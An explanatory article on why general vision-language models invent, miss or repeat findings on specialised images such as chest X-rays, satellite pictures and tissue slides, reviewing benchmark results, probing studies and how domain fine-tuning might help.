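# Why general vision-language models hallucinate and repeat themselves in specialised domains, and whether domain fine-tuning fixes it

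## What is a vision-language model, and what goes wrong in specialised domains?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Some papers call it a "multimodal large language model". People use these models to caption photographs, read receipts and answer questions about charts, and researchers have tried them on radiology reports, tissue samples and satellite pictures. A general model is one trained for broad use, mostly on images and text from the web, with no extra training on any particular domain.

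A general vision-language model usually describes a photograph of a kitchen well. Given a chest X-ray or a page in an unusual script, the same model may describe things that are not there, miss real details, or repeat one sentence until the software cuts it off. The usual remedy is domain fine-tuning, which means further training on data from that domain. Whether this works depends on which part of the process has gone wrong, so it helps to follow one image through a model first.

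### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vector summarises what the patch looks like and, because the encoder passes information between patches, also contains some information about its surroundings. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained models on images of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 14 × 14, which gives 16 patches per side and 256 in all. For the later stage of training, they doubled the image's side length because reading text and charts needs fine detail, which raised the number of patches to 1,024.

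A language model can't use these vectors directly, because they have the wrong length and are in a different numerical space from its word vectors. The projector converts them into a form it can use. In Qwen3-VL, the projector is a small two-layer network that also merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one vector, called a visual token. In the previous Qwen generation, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the image vectors then go into the language model's context alongside the word vectors, and the model treats them like any other token.

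The area of an image that each visual token covers varies a lot. MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, takes images of 896 × 896 pixels. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 21,760 visual tokens for a stack of 85 CT slices, or 256 per slice, so each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. On a chest X-ray 40 cm across, that is a square about 2.5 cm on a side. A token's vector can encode a good deal about that square, but a thin fracture line may still be lost in the encoding.

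The language model then writes the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. Write $v$ for the visual tokens, $q$ for the tokens of the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the answer. The probability of the whole answer, in the form that Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is

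$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid v, q, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ means everything the model has written before position $i$. So three things feed each new word: the image, the question and the model's own earlier output. Nothing in the formula fixes how much each of them counts. After the words "small left pleural", the word "effusion" is likely whatever the picture shows, because those words so often occur together in radiology reports. That expectation from text patterns alone is the language prior.

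A model stops writing when it produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit set by the software. It learns to produce the marker like any other token. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma team, Google DeepMind, 2026) warns that the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the team's models use different end markers, and that anyone who fine-tunes either version has to add the right one.

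The three-part design has exceptions. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and instead uses one large matrix multiplication to map raw patches straight into the language model. Kimi K3 has an encoder, but its developers trained it from scratch together with the rest of the model. Brown and colleagues compared these options using the same total compute. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without an encoder did worse on visual questions, especially those that involved reading text and charts. These results come from general benchmarks, so the ranking may be different for X-rays.

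### How a general model gets its training

Training starts with image-text pretraining. The encoder usually learns first, on its own, to match images with their captions. Qwen3-VL starts from an encoder called SigLIP 2, which was trained on 40 billion image-text samples, according to a figure cited by Brown and colleagues. Developers then attach the encoder to a language model already trained on text. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and kept the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained all three parts on roughly two trillion more tokens, including plain text so that the model would keep its language ability.

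Some developers keep both the encoder and the language model frozen. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes connecting a frozen encoder to frozen language models, the largest with 743 billion parameters, by training a projector of about 50 million parameters. The choice of which parts to train also matters in fine-tuning, because new data can change only those parts.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to, using examples that contain an instruction, a good response and usually an image. Qwen3-VL's set has about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. In their survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that most instruction data describes what is in the picture, while examples with a negative answer or a refusal are rare. Models trained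 this way tend to answer "Yes" regardless of the question.

The last stage is preference or reinforcement training. The model produces its own answers instead of copying given ones, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people, another model or a rule. Some preference methods train on stored pairs of better and worse answers instead of scoring new ones. The Qwen team used this stage partly to fix problems, including what its report calls "excessive repetition".

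### What makes a domain specialised

General vision-language models fail in specialised domains mostly because those subjects are rare in their training data. Web collections hold billions of image-text pairs, but a few subjects take up most of them. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this long tail and a blunt countermeasure, duplicating the captions from under-represented subjects. An earlier paper, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), linked a model's performance on a concept to how often that concept appears in pretraining data. Its test set of the rarest concepts in one large web collection includes the Irish wolfhound and the Kentucky warbler, and an uncommon lung disease is presumably rarer than either.

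Data collected from a specialised domain also has a long tail of rare concepts. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) analysed the captions of 97,364 radiology images and found 2,646 distinct medical concepts. The 32 most common accounted for half of all occurrences, while the 1,000th most common appeared only 36 times.

Some specialised images must be converted before the encoder can accept them. A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of density values, but the MedGemma encoder takes flat colour pictures with 256 levels per channel. Google's team therefore cuts the scan into slices and puts a different range of densities into each colour channel: a wide range in red, soft tissue in green, and brain tissue and fresh bleeding in blue. The resulting false-colour pictures look unlike ordinary images on the web.

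Vocabulary is another difficulty. The review *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes radiology reports as dense with jargon, abbreviations and unstated reasoning. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Medicine*, give the example of "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which a model may split into "card-io-me-gal-y". I doubt the splitting alone matters much, since language models routinely assemble long words from pieces.

 

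Specialised training data can also create the opposite mismatch. According to *MedLayBench-V* (2026), medical image datasets come exclusively from professional literature, so a model trained on them can learn to connect a picture with "pneumothorax" but get no practice with "collapsed lung".

Labelled examples are scarce because experts have to make them. Labelling a tissue slide, unlike a photograph of a dog, requires a pathologist. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google adapted the encoder with over 33 million medical image-text pairs, of which 32.6 million were patches of tissue slides. All other kinds of medical image together came to about 635,000, compared with the 40 billion samples used to train SigLIP 2.

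Finally, the differences that matter in specialised images are small. A collapsed lung may show up on a chest X-ray only as a faint line near the ribs, so the image looks nearly identical to a healthy one to a layperson. Web captions rarely depend on details this small.

Other domains share these traits to different degrees. Satellite images have an unfamiliar viewpoint and small objects. Documents are an exception because general models are trained on so many of them. Qwen3-VL's pretraining data included 30 million in-house samples for text recognition and 3 million PDFs from a public web crawl. Ordinary printed pages are therefore familiar to these models, and problems arise with old handwriting, rare scripts and unusual layouts.

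### Four ways to fail on one X-ray

Hallucination is output that the image, or established fact, does not support. Bai and colleagues distinguish describing objects that are absent from missing objects that are present, and note that research on everyday images has concentrated on the first because people mind it more. In medicine, both can harm patients, since an invented collapsed lung can lead to a needless chest tube and missed fluid can delay drainage (Wang and Li, 2026). *HalluCXR*, their test of six models on chest X-rays, found such errors in 62% to 82% of outputs, depending on the model.

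Suppose an X-ray shows a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left side and nothing else wrong. The patient and all the outputs in this table are invented.

| Failure | Definition | Invented output |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Reporting something that is not in the image | "There is a pneumothorax on the right." |
| Omission | Failing to report something that is in the image | "The heart is normal in size and the ribs are intact." (the whole report) |
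| Repetition loop | Repeating the same words or sentences until the output is cut off | "Small left effusion. Small left effusion. Small left effusion. Small left" |
| Template output | Giving nearly the same generic text for different images | "No acute abnormality." (also the output for the previous ten patients) |

The categories overlap. The template sentence is wrong for this patient because it misses the effusion, but it would be true of a healthy one. Recognising it as a template requires comparing the reports for several images. Wang and Li count template text among their eight types of hallucination, alongside errors such as naming the wrong side of the body or overstating the severity of a finding. Treating template text separately avoids labelling a true sentence as a hallucination.

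The loop contains nothing false, so a scoring method that only checks for false statements would pass it, even though no doctor could use the report. A model can also loop on a finding it has made up. Papers often call this looping "text degeneration".

All four failures also occur in other domains. In a transcription, a fabrication is a word that is not on the page, an omission is a skipped line, and a loop may be one table row repeated for pages.

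### Kinds of domain fine-tuning

Domain fine-tuning produces a specialised model, and the exact model it started from is called the base model. For example, the base model of MedGemma 4B is Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning methods differ in the data they need and in the parts of the model they usually change.

Continued pretraining needs a large body of domain text or image-caption pairs, but nobody has to write questions and answers. It usually changes the language model, often the projector, and sometimes the encoder. For the first MedGemma, Google adapted the encoder, then trained the language model further on a mixture of 10% medical images and 90% general data to preserve its existing abilities. For MedGemma 1.5, which has the same architecture, Google froze the encoder and trained only the language model.

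In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers to given inputs. Gundersen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on more than a million pairs of chest X-rays and exchanges about them: reports, lists of abnormalities, marked locations and conversations that another AI model had generated. This kind of training mostly changes the language model, sometimes along with the projector, but some versions train less of the system. Ye and Tang list R2GenGPT, a report-writing model whose developers trained only the small module between the encoder and a frozen language model.

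Gundersen and colleagues also note as a weakness that the method rewards matching the next token, regardless of clinical usefulness. In a reference report that reads "no pneumothorax", the word "no" is one token among many, although the patient's treatment may depend on it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, and it needs no special data. It keeps an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers usually add these matrices to the language model, but they can also add them to the encoder.

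Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, making the better answer in each pair more likely. For the invented X-ray, a pair might set "small left effusion" against "small left effusion and a right pneumothorax". The common method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), usually changes the language model, often through LoRA. Experts can pick the better answer, but their time is expensive. Gundersen and colleagues cite two chest X-ray projects, CheXalign and CheXPO, that built their pairs automatically. Their own system instead used reinforcement learning, drawing eight answers per prompt and scoring each against the reference report.

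### Four questions inside one

"Does fine-tuning fix it?" is too coarse a question for failures this different.

Training might add knowledge, such as what an effusion is called and what it looks like. There is some reason to think general models lack this knowledge. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compared what a simple classifier could extract from the models' image features with their answers in dialogue. It found that in specialised domains the bottleneck was semantic understanding rather than telling the images apart.

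But a model can learn the whole vocabulary of radiology and still write from its language prior, so it is hard to tell whether training has also improved its use of the image. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models use visual information much better when they can attach a known name to it, which suggests that learning new words could also improve a model's use of the image. The new words could equally make its guesses more plausible. One way to find out is to swap the image and see whether the answer changes.

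Training may not teach a model when not to answer. A false-premise question, which assumes something untrue about the image, tests this. If the model is asked "Which rib is fractured?" about the invented X-ray, the only correct response is to object. Fine-tuning data that contains only confident answers gives the model no examples of objecting. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes adding data that encourages hedging and refusals, and reports that this improved factual accuracy without harming other results.

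It isn't obvious why more medical knowledge would stop a model from repeating itself. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* treats repetition as a separate problem that occurs too rarely for ordinary reinforcement training to correct efficiently. The team collected prompts known to trigger repetition and penalised it on those prompts. An ordinary collection of X-ray reports contains no such prompts, but it does contain thousands of examples of reports that end, which may help a model learn when to stop.

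## How often do general models hallucinate on specialised images?

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, May 2026) reports error rates of 62% to 82%, averaged over three kinds of question. The same model could err 21% of the time on one kind and 97% on another, so the results depend heavily on the kind of question asked.

### Counting errors on 856 chest X-rays

Wang and Li took 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from a single-hospital research collection. Software had labelled each image with whichever of 12 abnormal findings the radiologist's report mentioned. By these labels, 153 X-rays were normal, 212 showed one finding and the rest showed several. Six models answered three prompts about every image, producing 15,408 outputs. One prompt asked for a description of everything visible, another asked whether a named finding was present, and the third asked for a differential diagnosis, which is a list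 of conditions that could explain the image.

Five of the six models were general. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, is a medical model that compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports the close matches instead of generating text. BiomedCLIP had the lowest error rate, 61.9%. The general models' error rates ranged from 67.1% to 82.3%.

A keyword program checked every output against the labels, allowing for negations such as "no evidence of". It counted findings that were absent from the labels as fabrications, and labelled findings that the output left out as omissions. It did not count mentioning a finding that the radiologist had called uncertain as an error. Two co-authors trained in clinical informatics also labelled 250 outputs by hand. Compared with these hand labels, 97.6% of the program's flags were correct, and it caught 94.3% of the faulty outputs.

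The severity ratings are much less reliable. For five of the models, a Gemini model acting as judge assigned them, and it flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that human annotators considered clean. Its severity scores were within one point of the human scores 97.1% of the time, but that is weak evidence of agreement on a three-point scale. The paper's claim that 36% to 80% of outputs contain a clinically dangerous error is therefore a loose estimate.

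This table gives the percentage of outputs in which the keyword program found an error.

| Model | All outputs | Description | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis | Normal X-rays only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2 | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 | 89.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1 | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 69.3 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
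| Qwen2-VL | 82.3 | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 | 43.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9 | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 7.6 |

The differential diagnosis column is the least informative. A good differential names conditions the patient may not have, and a keyword program will tend to count those as fabrications. The description column is more worrying, because the task there was only to describe what was visible.

The low hallucination rates on yes/no questions partly reflect an imbalance in the correct answers. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of these questions, so a model that always said "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time, almost exactly the rate of Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on present and absent findings, so that guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.7% and LLaVA-NeXT 50.0%. GPT-5.1 made more errors in total but scored 74.2%.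 Qwen2-VL, by contrast, mostly answered "no".

### Which errors the models made

Wang and Li counted 44,888 errors across all outputs. Half were fabrications and 30% were omissions. The rest included faulty reasoning, wrong severity, invented details, findings on the wrong side and template text. LLaVA-NeXT produced two thirds of the template text.

The models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. Fabrication rates were highest for lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). Omission rates were highest for a widened central chest (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and collapsed lungs (71.2%), although only 18 images showed a fracture and 21 a collapsed lung. This pattern is consistent with the models relying on how often findings appear in their training data.

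Wang and Li also report that 51.9% of errors on normal X-rays got the top severity rating, against 27.4% to 43.8% in the other groups. This follows partly from the definitions, since any false finding in a healthy patient could lead to needless treatment. The pattern mostly disappears when one counts outputs with severe errors instead of individual errors. By that measure, only Gemini 3 Flash made severe errors most often on normal images, in 66.7% of its outputs.

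The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of error. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and nearly three quarters of those responses contained an error.

### Length limits and voting

Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, against 402 for clean ones. Flagging every answer above 745 characters would catch 69% of the faulty answers and wrongly flag 11% of the clean ones. But much of this effect comes from the type of question, because yes/no answers are both shorter and less often wrong. Comparing faulty and clean answers to the same prompt is a fairer test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, length scored 0.79 for differential diagnoses, 0.65 for descriptions and 0.45 for yes/no questions, which makes it a weak signal for someone who wants a written report.

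Wang and Li also let the six models vote on each finding. When one vote was enough to report a finding, the fabrication rate was 32.9% and the omission rate 12.4%. When three models had to agree, fabrication fell to 5.4% but omission rose to 53.0%. Giving more weight to models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy gave a better compromise of 9.9% fabrication and 35.8% omission.

The paper's headline result is an 84.8% cut in fabrication, achieved by weighting each model separately for each finding. The cut is measured against the single-vote rule, which accepts any finding reported by at least one of the six models. Nobody would use the models that way, and the gain over one good model is smaller. The weighted version also missed 51.9% of the real findings.

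### How far to trust these rates

The labels record what a radiologist wrote, which may be less than what the image shows. If the radiologist left out a minor or long-standing abnormality, a model that mentions it is scored as having fabricated it. The three open models date from 2024, and Wang and Li ran them in a compressed 4-bit form that may have made them worse. The study also has no everyday photographs for comparison, so on its own it can't show that the medical domain caused the errors.

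Tests on other medical images suggest that the failures concentrate in fine detail. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested models on combined PET/CT cancer scans, each paired with a statement that was true or subtly wrong. GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models almost always noticed when a statement named an organ from the wrong part of the body, with F1 scores of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On statements about a lesion's features or the final diagnosis, they scored 0.61 to 0.73. Half of the statements of each kind are false, so a model that rejected all of them would score about 0.67.

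In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) used 1,000 questions and found that results also vary with the type of scan. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily invent fewer findings. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) reports that, of six models tested on brain MRI, Gemma 4 12B did best on multiple-choice questions but invented findings for about 13% of inputs that supported none, which was close to the highest rate.

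### Satellite images, factories and farms

General models hallucinate about as readily on satellite images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, gave seven general models 371 questions about satellite and aerial pictures and had them write out their reasoning. Three AI judges then voted on whether any statement lacked support in the image. The share of answers with an unsupported statement ranged from 47.4% for GPT-4o to 61.2% for the small Qwen3-VL-4B, and was 49.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most errors were objects that weren't there or wrong attributes such as colour.

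LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, hallucinated in 47.7% of its answers, about as often as GPT-4o, even though it did worse in the same paper's accuracy tests. This is probably because a single unsupported statement in the reasoning counted as a hallucination, so models that explain more have more chances to make one. The three judges also didn't always agree. When the other two gave the same verdict, Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with them about 21% of the time.

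Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RSHallu*, relied on human experts instead. Their benchmark has 2,023 questions, some with false premises, such as asking where a ship is in an image without one. The experts graded 300 answers from each model, giving 1 for an answer free of hallucination, 0 for a clear hallucination and 0.5 where they couldn't tell. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 53%, Qwen2-VL 68% and mPLUG-Owl3, another open general model, 69%.

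Because satellite pictures come from different sensors, this benchmark also includes questions about the picture itself, such as whether it is a colour image or a panchromatic one (a greyscale image from a single broad band of light). mPLUG-Owl3 scored only 17% on these questions, against 87% on whether particular objects were present. This kind of error would rarely come up with everyday photos.

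There is less evidence for factories and farms. *MMAD* (2024) tests general models on industrial inspection. It draws on four datasets and has seven subtasks, which range from deciding whether a product is defective to locating and describing the defect, according to *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026). But *MMAD* is a multiple-choice test, a format that *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises as unlike a real inspection. Models only pick from given options and can't make up defects of their own, so *MMAD* can't supply a fabrication rate comparable to those above.

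In farming, *AgMMU* (2025) used more than 116,000 real exchanges between users and experts to build questions about plant symptoms, species, pests and treatment. It found that the models of the time struggled greatly with these questions.

### Do the same models do better on everyday photos?

General models probably hallucinate more often on specialised images than on ordinary photographs, but we can't tell from the available numbers how much more. The closest comparison is for LLaVA-1.5, which researchers have tested on both kinds of image. POPE is a standard test of whether a model can tell if a named object is present in an ordinary photograph. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 86% to 88% on it for LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model. On the questions in *RSHallu* about whether objects exist in a satellite image, LLaVA-1.5 scored 56%.

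That gap is large, but the evaluations differ in more than their images. The POPE scores come from models using a method that reduces hallucination, and the models would do somewhat worse without it. *RSHallu* deliberately includes trick questions, and F1 scores and expert grades measure different things.

A 50% error rate doesn't prove that a model is working outside its domain, because hard questions about everyday images can also produce high error rates. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) asks general questions about objects across several images. GPT-5 answered 63.1% correctly. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the same size that *HalluCXR* tested, answered 49.1% correctly.

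*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compares the same models, scored the same way, on cases from different medical specialties. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemma 3 all had higher hallucination scores in radiology than in any of seven other specialties. For GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, the score was 0.124 in radiology and 0.056 in neurology. This fits the idea that the models' main difficulty is reading unfamiliar images, though radiology cases may be harder for other reasons too.

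### The newest models

General models hallucinate on specialised images less often than they used to, but the problem is still common. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla et al., 2026) tested nine recent commercial models on 507 cases from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. Each image came with a yes/no question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?". On 288 images without a lesion, the models reported a finding in 9.0% to 30.9% of cases. On images with a lesion, they answered correctly in 83% to 89% of cases.

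The same test included some older and smaller models, which makes it possible to compare generations on identical images.

| Model | False findings on lesion-free images (%) | Lesion images answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.0 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.3 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5 | 55.3 |
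| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7 | 14.4 |

Gemini 4 Argon made a third as many false reports as Gemini 3.1 Pro without missing more lesions. The open Qwen models improved mainly at recognising real lesions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 still reported something on about one in four lesion-free images.

The true hallucination rates may be somewhat lower. On 26 of the 288 images, at least seven of the nine models reported a finding, and Gurram and colleagues say some of these reports may be correct.

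A rough comparison with *HalluCXR* also suggests progress. The average of the success rates on images with and without a lesion is about 80% for GPT-6 Astra and 89% for Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 74% on *HalluCXR*. However, the images are different, and Gurram and colleagues left out very small lesions and diffuse chest findings. They also asked only yes/no questions in this test, so it is unclear how often the newest models invent something in a full report, where older models did far worse than on yes/no questions.

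The newest models don't answer from the question alone. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the image with a plain grey rectangle, none of the nine models reported the finding, and all nine responded with a request for a better image. But when software painted over only the lesion, the models reported it in 41% to 62% of cases. Some of those reports may be justified, because specialists who didn't know which images were edited still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the other 20, which the specialists judged clear, the models reported the finding 43% of the time.

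The models also had difficulty with unedited images. One test used 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, with a polyp in only one frame of each pair. GPT-6 Astra found the polyp in 64% of the frames that had one, though this generous figure counts requests for a better picture as successes. On the polyp-free frames, it answered "absent" or referred the case to a human 68% of the time. The corresponding figures for Gemini 4 Argon were 68% and 79%.

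For satellite images, the evidence of progress is mostly accuracy scores. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores over four satellite benchmarks of 53.5% for GPT-4o, 61.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer open model small enough to run on a single graphics card. These gains are only indirect evidence about hallucination, because a wrong answer isn't always an invented one.

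Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on everyday and specialised images. They too measured accuracy, and they deliberately chose hard benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra read text as well as people do (98.1 against 98.0) but scored 77.0 on general visual recognition, where people score 98.9. It scored 86.0 on medical image questions, while the best earlier model scored 81.5.

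The results were much worse where the task depended on small, specialised distinctions. On microscope images of tissue, the six models scored between 14 and 24, compared with 57 for a dedicated model and 82 for humans. The six models could often find the cell nuclei but struggled to identify the cell types. When asked to mark described objects in satellite images, the best of the six scored 26, compared with 75.5 for a dedicated model.

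## Why does unfamiliar imagery lead a model to invent content?

Several faults can make a vision-language model get a finding wrong. The table describes four, using the hypothetical X-ray with a small pleural effusion on the left.

| Possible cause | What goes wrong with the effusion | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The encoder's vectors don't record the blurred corner of the lung where the fluid collects | Even a classifier trained for the task can't find effusions in the encoder's output |
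| Mapping failure | The vectors record the blurring, but the model hasn't learned to connect it with the word "effusion" | A classifier finds the effusions, although the model's own answers miss them |
| Misunderstood term | The model doesn't know what "effusion" means | Explaining the word in the prompt helps |
| Strong language prior | The model has weak evidence of fluid but writes "the lungs are clear", as many reports do | The answer stays the same when the image changes |

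The first three faults explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it makes one up. A language model has to produce a next word whether or not the image supports one. If the visual evidence is missing or unusable, the language prior largely determines that word. An encoding or mapping failure can therefore produce the same kind of output as an overly strong prior, and researchers need to examine the model's internals or change its input to tell them apart.

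### The "mapping deficiency" study

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to separate the first three causes. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, on 20 image-classification datasets. GPT-4V and Gemini scored 97% and 99% on PACS, a set of everyday objects in different visual styles. On nine medical and molecular datasets, the paper describes all the models' results as near-random. For example, no model scored above 57% on Camelyon17, where the task is to tell whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains cancer and guessing would give 50%.

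Some scores were lower than guessing would produce. One small model, kosmos-2, got 0% on several two-choice questions, probably because it didn't answer in the required form. The molecular tasks are also a weak test of vision, because it is hard to judge from a drawing whether a molecule is biologically active.

To test whether the models misunderstood the terms, the researchers added an introduction to each prompt that described the field and explained every category. Average accuracy changed by less than five points for seven of the ten models tested. Emu-2 gained 8.7 points, while GPT-4V lost 18.5. On one two-way molecular task, GPT-4V fell to 2%, presumably because it declined to answer or ignored the format. The longer prompts clearly affected more than the models' understanding of the terms. Still, if vocabulary had been the main problem, the gains would probably have been larger and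 more consistent.

The researchers tested for encoding failure with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors of a model whose weights stay fixed. They took the vectors from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The probe identified 84% of skin lesions correctly, against 53% for GPT-4V and 41% for Gemini. On chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, it scored 74%, against 6% for GPT-4V and 8% for Gemini. The researchers reasoned that most modern models extract visual features better than CLIP does, so the encoder was unlikely to be the bottleneck. The remaining explanation was what they called "mapping deficiency", a poor connection between visual features and meanings.

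This step of the argument is weak. The probe learned from labelled examples of each task, while the chat models had none. Its success shows that CLIP's vectors contain useful information, but not that each tested model's encoder and projector preserve it. The probe also scored 100% on a satellite dataset where GPT-4V and Gemini scored 22% and 27%. A perfect score on such a hard task suggests that the probe had an easier version of the test, or that its training and test images overlapped.

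A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers put labelled example images into the prompts of GPT-4V and Gemini. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the models' weights unchanged. The researchers also simplified the tasks to a choice between two equally common groups, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4V, no examples | GPT-4V, 8 examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, 8 examples |
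|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 44.9 | 91.7 | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| COVID-19 CT scans | 44.3 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 79.0 |
| Skin lesions | 53.9 | 74.2 | 54.0 | 72.2 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 48.4 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Molecular activity (one of three sets) | 44.7 | 27.2 | 50.3 | 45.3 |

The examples raised accuracy on X-rays and skin lesions, so the models' own encoders must have supplied some useful visual information. This supports the mapping explanation. The examples hardly helped on lymph-node tissue, so encoding failure remains possible there.

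Examples can also raise accuracy by giving a model an irrelevant feature to rely on. Another test used examples in which an irrelevant feature matched the category, then reversed the match in the test images. GPT-4V's accuracy on coloured digits fell from 90% to 49% with two such examples. Some of the gain on COVID-19 X-rays could likewise come from differences between hospitals or scanners. Examples also shift which answers a model favours. When seven of the eight examples came from one group, Gemini's accuracy on the COVID-19 X-rays was 70%, compared with 83% for a balanced set.

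Mapping failure is a good explanation for some of these results, but the study doesn't show that it is the main cause everywhere. The study also didn't directly test the language prior.

### Following the signal through the model

Later studies trained probes on the models' own internal vectors, and for everyday photographs the results mostly support the mapping explanation. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model named the right category for 23% of the images. The best method of choosing a category by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each name reached 48%. A probe on the model's last layer reached 77%, not far below the 85% that a classifier achieved on the encoder's output.

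Most of the information was therefore still present at the end of the model, but the model couldn't turn it into the right name. Training only the projector on ImageNet raised accuracy to 86%, which is hard to explain if the encoder had failed to capture the relevant details.

Studies of other tasks disagree about where the problem arises. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as finding matching points in two pictures. The models often scored near chance, although probes at every layer did about as well as the vision encoder alone. Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model failed to interpret the information it received.

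*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead points to the hand-off from the vision encoder to the language model. In three models, probes could recover the positions of points on a chart perfectly from the encoder but less well from the language model. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projector's output. They could predict which questions the models would struggle with from the image regions they reconstructed least accurately.

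Weak visual features don't always lead to a wrong answer. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disrupted the processing that adds context from the surrounding image to each visual feature, and found that the language model could largely compensate for the loss.

On medical images, there is more reason to suspect the encoder. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed probes throughout 14 open medical models, several of them adapted from general Qwen models. The tasks were to classify breast ultrasounds, CT scans for COVID-19 and children's chest X-rays for pneumonia. Probe accuracy was similar before and after the projector. The encoder and the language model varied much more from one medical model to another, and Zhu and colleagues identified them as the main bottlenecks.

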